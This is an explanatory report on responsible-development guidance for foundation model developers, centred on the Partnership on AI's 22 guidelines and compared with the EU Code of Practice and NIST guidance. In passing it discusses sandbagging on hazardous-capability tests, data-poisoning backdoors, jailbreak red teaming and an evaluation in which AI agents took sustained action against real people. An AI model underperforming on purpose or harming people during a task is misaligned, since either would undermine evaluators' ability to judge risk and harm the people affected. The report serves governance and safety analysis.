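# Responsible development guidance for foundation model developers, from research to societal impact

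## What is stage-by-stage guidance for foundation model developers?

Stage-by-stage guidance for foundation model developers is advice on what an organisation should do while researching and training a large general-purpose AI model, before releasing it and after releasing it. It usually also covers the model's effects on society. Most of it is voluntary. The fullest example comes from the Partnership on AI, a US nonprofit that brings together AI companies, universities, campaign groups and media organisations. In October 2023 it published *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (the PAI Guidance), a set of 22 guidelines, and in July 2024 it added a companion resource on openly released models.

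### Foundation models and their providers

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the data well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model without asking the organisation that made it.

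The model provider, or developer, is the organisation that trains the model and makes it available. It is part of a value chain. Partnership on AI's online version of the guidance lists the suppliers of computing power, cloud services and data upstream of the provider. Downstream, it lists the developers who build applications, the consumers who use them and the people affected by that use. In medical AI, for instance, the doctor is the consumer and the patient is the affected person. One company can have several of these roles, as OpenAI does by both training models and running ChatGPT.

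A provider's choices affect the applications built on its model. Suppose a provider trains a model on text that associates engineering with men. A recruitment firm then uses the model to build a CV screener, a school uses it to build a careers adviser, and a bank uses it to build a tool for assessing business plans. None of them saw the training data, but all three tools may start with the same bias. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) warn of correlated failures like this, in which one flaw appears in many high-stakes settings at once. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly says that applications may inherit risks of deliberate misuse from the underlying model. It adds that the original developer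 knows most about the model's design and can reduce those risks early, for many applications at once.

An application's risks come only partly from its foundation model. The application's developer can add safeguards, or put a fairly safe model to a dangerous use. NIST also stresses that misuse depends on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences. Guidance for model providers can therefore address only part of the problem, and the Partnership on AI leaves the evaluation of specific uses to application developers.

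### Principles, guidance, standards, codes and laws

Documents that tell developers how to behave include principles, guidance and technical standards. Principles state aims. The best known are the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Guidance, such as the PAI Guidance, turns aims into suggested actions. Technical standards set out requirements or methods that many organisations can apply in the same way, and some are precise enough for an auditor to check compliance. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how an organisation should set up and maintain a management system for AI. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026) uses certification against this standard as a sign of a provider's maturity.

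A code of practice is a set of detailed commitments that organisations can sign, sometimes as a way to comply with a statute, as with the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU Code). A law applies whether or not a developer agrees to it. For example, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, those building the most advanced models, to disclose how they govern AI and reduce its risks (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026).

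These labels are less clear in practice. ISO/IEC 23894 is a standard, but *CENTRY* (2026) describes its content as guidance on managing AI risk. A "code of conduct" may have no basis in statute. A practice can also move from one kind of document to another. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn risk-management practices into legal requirements.

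### The Partnership on AI

Technology companies announced the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016. Its early funding came from multi-year grants by Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, according to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*. *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists a much wider membership, including OpenAI and most of the founding companies as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the BBC, the Oxford Internet Institute and UNICEF. Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are not listed, although an Anthropic employee sat on the working group that helped draft the guidance.

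Partnership on AI is small compared with the companies it advises. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) for 2024 shows revenue of about $9.0 million and expenses of about $8.4 million. According to its 2025 annual report, 53% of revenue was corporate and 47% philanthropic. Every for-profit partner makes an annual contribution. The philanthropic funders include Humanity AI, a pooled fund that gave $500,000 in May 2026 (Partnership on AI, 2026).

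More than half the income therefore comes from companies, and several of the corporate partners train the models that the guidance covers. Partnership on AI has some protections against corporate influence. It treats its main corporate gifts as general support that donors cannot tie to a project, its bylaws give for-profit and non-profit organisations equal numbers of board seats, and its directors approve overall strategy but do not decide what a project concludes. These rules make it hard for a funder to dictate a recommendation, but they protect less against the pressure of knowing that a company unhappy with the guidance could stop giving. None of this shows that companies changed the text in their favour, but it is a reason to examine how demanding each guideline is.

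### The 22 guidelines

The PAI Guidance has five guidelines for research and development, six for the period before deployment, four for the period after it and seven on societal impact.

| Research and development | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment | Societal impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan for new risks | 6. Internal evaluation | 12. Monitoring | 16. Third-party inspection |
| 2. Responsible iteration | 7. External evaluation | 13. Incident reporting | 17. Responsible labour sourcing |
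| 3. Security vulnerabilities | 8. Red teaming | 14. Decommissioning | 18. Human rights due diligence |
| 4. Pre-systems card | 9. Public reporting | 15. Transparency reporting standards | 19. Feedback mechanisms |
| 5. Risk-management structures | 10. Downstream documentation | | 20. Environmental impacts |
| | 11. Safeguards against unsafe use | | 21. Synthetic content disclosure |
| | | | 22. Labour market risks |

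A pre-systems card is a document that discloses, before development starts, how the provider plans to test the model and manage its risks. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm so that the provider can fix the faults. Public reporting includes a "key ingredient list", which can cover the computing power, architecture and training data behind a model. The number of guidelines that apply depends on how capable the model is and how the provider releases it. The full set of 22 applies only to a frontier model that the provider offers through an interface it controls.

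For most guidelines, Partnership on AI separates baseline practices, the minimum it suggests, from recommended practices, which go further. For example, the baseline in Guideline 20 for a frontier model under restricted access is to set up a way to measure environmental impacts such as energy use and carbon emissions, and to monitor and report them. Using those figures to help decide which models to develop is only recommended, so a provider can report high figures, leave its plans unchanged and still meet the baseline.

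Some baselines demand much more than others. For guideline 17, the provider must pay data enrichment workers, who label training data and check outputs, more than the local living wage, or hire vendors that do. An outsider with access to the payroll could check this. For guideline 7, the provider must give external evaluators "sufficient" access, computing resources and time, but nobody has defined what counts as sufficient. Guideline 15 perhaps has the lowest baseline. The provider need only join collaborative work on a reporting standard, and publishing periodic reports is a recommended extra. The Partnership on AI acknowledges this looseness and does not present the guidelines as complete instructions for implementation. Because the baselines vary so much, readers learn little from a provider's statement that it "meets the baseline" unless they know which guideline the provider means.

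### The risk map

The guidelines address a range of risks, sixteen of which Partnership on AI mapped along two axes. The first axis runs from model risk to application risk. Model risk comes from the model itself, for example from biased training data or weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Application risk arises when others use the model or build products on it. The second axis runs from known risk, which researchers understand reasonably well from evidence or past experience, to speculative risk, which people have not repeatedly observed or thoroughly studied.

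Three of the sixteen show how the definitions work:

- Bias and discrimination is a known model risk. It can enter through the training data, and researchers have measured it many times.
- Impersonation and fraud is a known application risk, since the harm occurs when someone uses a model to imitate another person's voice or writing.
- Help with making a biological weapon is best placed as a speculative application risk. NIST draws a similar line when it treats such weapons as a potential future harm and sexual images of real people made without their consent as a current one.

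How a risk is classified affects what a provider can do about it. A provider can address a model risk directly, but it often has to address an application risk through others, by documenting safe uses for developers or by building in ways to label synthetic media. It can add a known risk to a test suite right away, while a speculative risk first requires the kind of open-ended search that guideline 1 describes.

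The map does not show severity. A made-up citation and a nerve agent could appear at the same height if the evidence for each were equally good, so a provider cannot use the map alone to decide what to work on first. Barrett and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to set thresholds for the risk they will tolerate. The positions on the map also go out of date, as the Partnership on AI expected. The 2023 map includes cyberattacks under the automation of criminal activities. By 2026, Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns, a case cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A provider drawing the map today would have much more evidence about that risk.

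### Why the guidance follows stages

A provider knows different things about a model at different times and can respond in different ways. For example, a company might expect its next model to be good at finding flaws in software.

Before training, the company has no model to test, so it has to forecast the risks. NIST suggests that it start with "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar capabilities, and look at how people have misused them. It can then write down who might misuse the new model, which steps of an attack the model would help with, and how likely and how damaging the result would be. These forecasts are unreliable because, although more data and computing power tend to improve a model, they are a poor guide to which particular abilities will appear. Yet some of the cheapest remedies are available only at this stage. The company can begin with a smaller model,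 tighten its security before there are any weights to steal, or decide not to train the model.

Once the model exists, the company can measure what it could previously only guess. Red teamers can try to get the model to produce a working attack, and the company can respond by adding filters, limiting who gets access, or delaying release. But a red team may have less time and expertise than a determined attacker, and good performance on one task may be a poor predictor of performance on another.

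After release, developers can see what real users do with the model, which laboratory tests cannot show. A developer that has kept the weights behind its own interface can still restrict the model to fewer uses, suspend it or retire it, but one that has published the weights loses most of these options. Partnership on AI notes that the original developer then effectively cannot decommission systems that others have built with them. The decision before release matters far more in that case because the developer cannot undo it later.

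The stages overlap more than the table shows, and few of the tasks end when the next stage begins. Providers keep changing models after release, and the Partnership on AI encourages them to revisit the guidelines after a major update, such as adding video to a text model. NIST ties some of its objectives to particular stages but treats planning, protecting the model and disclosure as work for the whole lifecycle. It seems best to read a stage as the time when a certain kind of evidence or remedy first becomes available.

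The Partnership on AI applies its seven societal guidelines to the model's whole life rather than to a single stage. Workers label data before training and may check outputs long after release. A model uses energy while it trains and again each time someone runs it. A human rights assessment belongs before deployment, but complaints from the people affected mostly arrive later. All seven guidelines concern people and surroundings outside the company. This arrangement probably has a drawback, because developers must decide whether testing is complete by the release date but have no comparable deadline for decisions about labour markets or carbon emissions.

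### Four frameworks for comparison

Other bodies have covered much of the same ground with a different scope or a different arrangement.

The EU Code is the most closely tied to law. Its Safety and Security chapter gives providers of the most advanced models one way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

NIST AI 800-1 is a voluntary US document whose second public draft came out in January 2025. Its seven objectives deal only with deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, points out that the document therefore does not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination, both of which the PAI Guidance covers.

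The Berkeley profile, by Barrett and colleagues, builds on an earlier NIST framework and organises its advice by function (govern, map, measure and manage) instead of by stage. It sets nine high-priority steps as a minimum and assigns each task to whichever organisation in the value chain has the information or ability to carry it out.

The Hiroshima code of conduct, produced under Japan's G7 presidency in 2023, lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD runs a voluntary scheme in which these organisations report publicly on what they have done. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) draws on 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026.

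## What are developers asked to do during research and training?

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) includes a checklist for frontier models that providers will offer only through their own interface. Five of its guidelines cover research and training, when the provider decides what to train, how large to make the model and who can access the weights. The checklist gives baseline and recommended practices for each guideline.

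### Scanning for new risks

Under guideline 1, the provider should run evaluations and experiments to find signs of risks that nobody has described well yet. These include harm to society, malicious use and dangerous capabilities such as persuasion. The provider should also study what could go wrong if someone built the model into an unexpected product, estimate how likely and how serious each risk is, and repeat this work regularly, for example with outside red teamers. Beyond the baseline, Partnership on AI recommends working with governments, academics and other laboratories to find and disclose new risks.

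The company that expects its next model to be good at finding flaws in software could give its current model programs with known flaws and count how many it finds. That would measure a risk the company already had in mind. To scan for new risks, it might let security experts use the model freely for a week and report anything that surprised them.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* tells signatories of the EU Code to gather evidence from outside the model, and suggests incident databases, studies of rival models, forecasts of computing power, and interviews with experts or members of the public. Signatories then write scenarios for each risk. Barrett and colleagues add that developers should track an important risk even if nobody can measure it yet. Otherwise, a company could easily end up managing only the risks for which it has a benchmark.

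### Responsible iteration

Guideline 2 is to build the model in steps and use each step to correct the plan for the next. The company in the example might proceed like this:

1. Before training, it forecasts what the model will be able to do. It predicts that the model will find simple flaws but fail to turn them into working attacks.
2. It trains a smaller version.
3. It tests the smaller version with evaluations and red teaming, and fixes the problems it finds.
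4. It compares the results with the forecast. If the smaller version already writes working attacks, the forecast was too low and the company raises it.
5. It trains a larger version and tests again.
6. It lets a limited group of outsiders use the model in an experimental setting, and decides from the results how widely to release it.

All of this is part of the baseline. Keeping a record of each round and its lessons is only a recommended practice, as is asking domain experts and affected users for feedback. The record probably belongs in the baseline too, because without it a provider can keep revising its forecasts and nobody can later check how accurate they were.

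Partnership on AI describes responsible iteration as an emerging and less-explored safeguard. One reason for caution is that small models can be a poor guide to large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses training techniques that help little or even do harm at small scale but help much more at large scale. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a design called "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the network for each input, makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A company that tested only the smaller run would greatly underestimate the gain in the larger one.

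The larger run in that example uses 100,000 times as much computing as the smaller one. Smaller jumps between versions would reduce the surprise but cost more, since the last test model might be nearly as expensive as the final one. Test results can also mislead if a model performs below its real ability on a test for hazardous capabilities, a problem called "sandbagging" that Barrett and colleagues covered in more detail in their 2025 revision. A company that missed sandbagging at step 4 would lower its forecast when it should have raised it.

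### Protecting the model from theft and tampering

Under guideline 3, providers should have comprehensive cybersecurity from the start of development, because a model is worth stealing even before it is ready for release. They should run penetration tests, in which experts try to break into their systems, and analyse whether certain prompts could expose or manipulate the model. They should also check for data poisoning, where an attacker plants material in the training data to change the model's behaviour, and have a procedure for dealing with any weakness before deployment. Recommended extras include paying outsiders who report flaws and sharing lessons with other companies.

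Poisoning is a good reason to start early, because it can give a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Barrett and colleagues warn that removing a backdoor may prove intractable. A company that discovers one after training might have to retrain the model.

The weakness of this baseline is that what counts as "comprehensive" depends on the attacker. Defences that stop a small criminal group may do little against a national intelligence agency. Signatories of the EU Code therefore set a Security Goal, which names the attackers they intend to stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, and account for the model's current and expected capabilities. Signatories can add protections in stages as capabilities grow. The European Commission exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would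 gain little from stealing it.

### Pre-systems cards and safety cases

Guideline 4 is to produce a pre-systems card before research begins. The card outlines the intended approach to training data, the planned tests and safety evaluations, the provider's responsible AI practices and the development team. The provider updates it as the work goes on.

The name resembles those of two documents that developers publish at release, which describe what they have built rather than what they plan to build. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A system card usually also covers the wider product, including the safeguards around the model.

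Writing the plan first makes it harder to lower the standard later. Suppose the company states before training that outside experts will spend six weeks testing whether the model can write working attacks. If its system card then describes two weeks of testing by its own staff, readers can see what changed. Without the earlier document, they might assume that two weeks was the original plan. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for much the same reason.

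This only works if somebody outside the company sees the card, and the baseline does not ensure that. Partnership on AI presents the guideline as a form of disclosure, but the baseline practices are only to write the card, update it and submit it to regulators where the law requires. Review by independent experts is recommended but is not part of the baseline. A provider with no legal duty to submit the card could arguably keep it private and still meet the baseline, so the lack of a public card does not show that a company never wrote one. Partnership on AI notes that baseline practices for disclosure are still emerging, and its checklist links to no example that a provider could copy.

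Partnership on AI further recommends a safety case. In engineering, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Here the provider would argue that the model is safe enough to develop. The company's safety case might rest on three claims:

- The model probably won't be able to attack well-defended systems.
- If it can, tests during training will reveal this before any outsider has access.
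- Nobody will be able to steal the weights in the meantime.

This format lets critics see which claim they disagree with and how much depends on it. The claim about the model's abilities is a forecast and may well be wrong, but the company can still prevent an attack if the tests and the security are good enough.

The EU Code's closest equivalent to a pre-systems card comes later, in a report that signatories give the EU's AI Office by the time they release a model. They justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. As in a pre-systems card, they also describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ from current ones and which new safeguards they plan. These plans reach a regulator, but the European Commission does not require them before each new project begins.

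### Deciding whether to continue

The practices described so far produce evidence about risk, but they don't specify what evidence should make a provider stop training. The baseline for guideline 5 includes deciding when not to release a model, but not when to stop developing it. An unreleased model could still pose risks if someone stole it or the company used it internally.

Barrett and colleagues deal with this through go/no-go decisions. Before each major stage or investment, the developer checks or updates all nine of their minimum steps, then decides whether to proceed by judging the evidence against its risk thresholds. For the company in the example, one such decision would come just before it pays for the full-size run's computing power. That timing seems sensible, because once the company has spent the money it will be under pressure to use the result. Barrett and colleagues quote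 NIST's advice that when catastrophic risks are present, development should cease safely until the developer can manage them.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether such decisions take place. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) applied an earlier version of their profile to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, working retrospectively and using only public sources. They rated how fully each developer had carried out each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear where they found too little information. This helped to show what the steps mean for real models, but there is rarely public evidence of the meetings where developers decide whether to fund a training run.

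The EU Code has the most explicit stopping rule. Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which includes:

- measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached
- the safeguards that each tier would require
- estimates of when the provider will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far
- trigger points for lighter tests, set for example by elapsed time, development stage or the amount of computing used in training

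The company might define a tier as the ability to break into a well-defended system without human help, and test for it each time the computing used in training doubles. Signatories continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they add safeguards and assess the risks again before proceeding.

This is stricter than the PAI Guidance, although signatories still set their own tiers and decide what counts as acceptable, and must justify both to the AI Office. The timing is looser in one respect. A pre-systems card comes before research begins, but the European Commission lets a signatory confirm its Framework up to four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model in this class, as long as it does so at least two weeks before release. A company new to the Code might therefore finish its first Framework after training has started.

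### Who inside the company is responsible

For guideline 5, Partnership on AI suggests structures such as company-wide risk management, independent safety boards and ethics reviews. Providers should update their policies regularly, and telling the public how their internal governance works is a recommended practice. These suggestions do not establish who has the authority to delay a training run.

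Commitment 8 of the EU Code is more specific. It divides the work into four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research |
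| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking risk management, including through risk assessments | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's processes are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

Suppose the smaller version of the company's model reaches the cyberattack tier a week before the full-size run. The head of research must deal with the problem and cannot leave it to a safety team. The chief risk officer, who has no research schedule to protect, assesses the danger. The head of internal audit checks whether the company is following its own Framework and reports to the board committee. If the head of research did all three jobs, the person with the most to lose from a delay would also judge whether to delay.

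The separation has limits, since the head of research and the chief risk officer may both answer to the same chief executive. Signatories also commit to giving the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety tests may compete with training for the same chips. And they commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The European Commission suggests signs of one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and a policy of not retaliating against anyone who takes concerns to the authorities.

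A provider that adopts the whole arrangement in the table is presumed to have met this part of the commitment, but providers can divide the work differently. That flexibility seems to have caused some confusion. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the Code, identifies the division of responsibilities as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification and includes a detailed checklist for providers.

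### Can developers forecast what a model will be able to do?

Responsible iteration starts with a forecast, and so do the timelines in an EU Framework. The main objection to guidance for this stage is that nobody can forecast capabilities well enough before training. Much of the recent evidence concerns pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure progress by the loss on text the model has not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

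L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as e^L. A perplexity of 4 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss measurements for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Over nine months, the old trend would give a fall of about 0.017, while the new trend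 gives about 0.117.

That is a large error for someone extrapolating from past models, but we can't infer from it what OpenAI had predicted. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues that public information explains most of the jump. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. gw presents this as the explanation that alternatives must improve on, not as established fact. If it is right, people inside OpenAI could have predicted much of the jump. That would support asking developers for forecasts, but it would also mean that regulators can't easily check those forecasts.

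There is also some doubt about the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. The post calls this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data.

A more serious problem is that forecasting a model's loss accurately is not enough to forecast its capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss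 can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on this later phase.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A developer that predicted loss perfectly could therefore miss about half of the progress in capability. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

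Forecasting capability scores directly also has problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures and tested how well they predicted later ones. On three measures, progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves fitted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, a straight line worked best.

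Even with an accurate overall score, the company would not know whether its model will write working attacks. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a remark by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The claim is sweeping and hard to check, but a safety plan most needs forecasts of specific dangerous abilities. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly concern programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. They are little help in forecasting persuasion, one of the dangers listed in guideline 1.

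Testing a smaller version can correct a bad forecast only if the tests measure its capabilities accurately, which may be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

The objection is therefore strong against any plan that relies on a single forecast made before training, but weaker against the guidance, which tells providers to keep testing and updating. The European Commission lets signatories give their timelines as ranges or probabilities, and asks for a safety margin that reflects, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. A rough forecast can still be useful. If the company thinks its next model has a 20% chance of reaching the cyberattack tier, it can secure the weights as though the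 model will reach it. If the forecast turns out too high, the company will have spent too much on security, a much smaller mistake than leaving a dangerous model poorly protected.

Another option is to base the stopping rule on measurements. Pachocki proposes that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Nobody would then have to predict which abilities will appear at which loss. But if Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading models, a limit on loss alone could at most halve the speed of progress. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that laboratories would also have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which poses its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A workable limit would probably have to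 cover the later phases of training as well.

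## What are developers asked to test, disclose and restrict before release?

For the period before release, the PAI Guidance asks providers to test the model, let outsiders test it, publish the results, help the companies that will build on the model, and restrict dangerous uses (Guidelines 6 to 11). Each guideline on testing tells providers who get a bad result to address the risk and "adapt deployment plans accordingly". The guidance leaves providers to decide how bad a result must be for them to delay or cancel a release.

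### Internal evaluation

Under guideline 6, the provider's own staff test the model first. At a minimum, people from several fields, including ethics, security, social science and safety, evaluate it for unfairness, harmful outputs and new risks. They consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. They also record their methods, results and limitations, and what they did about each problem.

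Dangerous abilities are hard to test because a model may refuse the test tasks. Suppose a company gives its model 100 hacking tasks, and the model refuses 95 and solves four of the other five. The 4% success rate would mostly measure the refusals. An attacker who got around them might succeed on about 80% of tasks, although five attempts are too few to tell.

The final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls this problem "elicitation". Signatories must try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by giving it tools, allowing it more computing time or training it further. They must be at least as skilled at this as the attackers they are worried about, and must reduce the risk of sandbagging. Their tests must also be reproducible and fairly reflect how the model behaves outside the test. The PAI baseline has no equivalent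 standards of rigour.

Developers need to decide which test results would show that a model is too risky to release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic still relies on judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In one biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. But graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know which higher number would have changed it. Unless a company sets that number in advance, it can accept a long series of small increases because none seems big enough to stop a release.

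### Red teaming

Under guideline 8, the provider needs internal and external red teams throughout development. The external testers should include experts in the relevant field and people the model could affect. The provider should choose them in a way that rewards finding flaws, since testers hoping for another contract might otherwise prefer to find few.

Red teaming can prove that a model has a flaw, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, works once in every 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a team that makes 100 of them has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of seeing it work. The team would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. After release, a million attempts would produce about 1,000 successes.

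When the red team gets through, the provider should fix the weakness and test again, because a fix for one attack may not stop a variation on it. OpenAI describes a similar cycle for GPT-6 Astra, in which its own staff and outsiders tested the model against jailbreaks. The company found it significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but readers can't tell from a comparison with an older model how often attacks still succeed.

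### What outside evaluators need

The provider's testers work for an organisation that wants to release the model, which is a good reason to involve someone else. Under guideline 7, outside researchers get controlled access before release, and independent third parties audit the model. The provider must also guard against leaks. The EU Code gives a better idea than the PAI Guidance of what counts as "sufficient" access, computing resources and time:

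- Evaluators get more than the public interface. Where appropriate, they can study the model's internal activity and its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons), and use a version with as few safeguards as possible.
- They have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers to help fix bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is.
- They have time to design the tests, run them and analyse the results. The European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.
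- They do not depend on the provider for money, operations or management, and the provider cannot control their conclusions.

Testing before release often falls short of this guidance. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from fast development and soaring computing costs. Axios also reported that some get only days to test a model, and that limits on how quickly they can query it prevent thorough testing. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models itself, points out that companies provide pre-release access voluntarily. Evaluators who ask for too much could therefore be given less access.

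Partnership on AI adds a note to guideline 7 that robust third-party auditing "remains an open challenge". The checklist doesn't explain why, but part of the reason is that auditors need a standard to audit against, such as the accounting rules used to check a company's books. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Outsiders can still run useful tests, but they cannot yet certify that a model has passed.

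It is also unclear who should be trusted to do the work. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* lists open questions for 2026, including how outside assessors can demonstrate competence and independence, and what would create real demand for them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks that METR, the best-known evaluator, is not a meaningful check on the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research centre as METR. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify an accountant, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

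Social ties are a reason to discount a favourable verdict, but METR has published unfavourable ones. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The objection about authority seems stronger, because METR cannot compel a company to hand over data or postpone a model.

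Outside testing can also cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then resumed most of its work after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. These changes make the tests safer, but evaluators who restrict a model's tools may underestimate what it could do with them.

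### Evaluation and reporting under the EU Code

The EU Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to fewer models than the PAI Guidance, but its demands at this stage are mostly firmer.

| | PAI baseline | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Controlled access for outside researchers | Tests by qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Report to a regulator | Not among the six guidelines | Model Report to the AI Office |
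| Report to the public | Test methods and results, plus a key ingredient list | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Unacceptable risk | Address it and adapt deployment plans | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable |

The exceptions to outside evaluation are fairly wide. A signatory can skip it for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. It can also skip it if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception is a sensible response to a shortage of evaluators, but it lets a signatory release a frontier model that no outsider has tested.

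In the Model Report, signatories justify their decision to proceed and include all evaluation results relevant to the risks. They describe the access and resources that evaluators had, and attach any available outside reports. If no outsider took part, they explain why. They also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a provider from choosing the most flattering examples, but if a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, five samples have only a 23% chance of including a case. Signatories must also add any runs that matter to understanding a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more.

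Under the final Code of Practice, signatories create the report before release and give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. They may delay submission by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim version. That version must give their reasons for proceeding but need not include the full evaluation results, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees them. Signatories don't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model. *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the report as due before release, which is stricter than the final text.

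### The key ingredient list

Guideline 9 is to tell the public what went into the model and how it performed. The provider compiles this from its own records and the outside tests. The "key ingredient list" can include:

- the computing power used in training
- the number of parameters, or weights
- the architecture, meaning the design of the network
- the approach to training data
- the model's documentation

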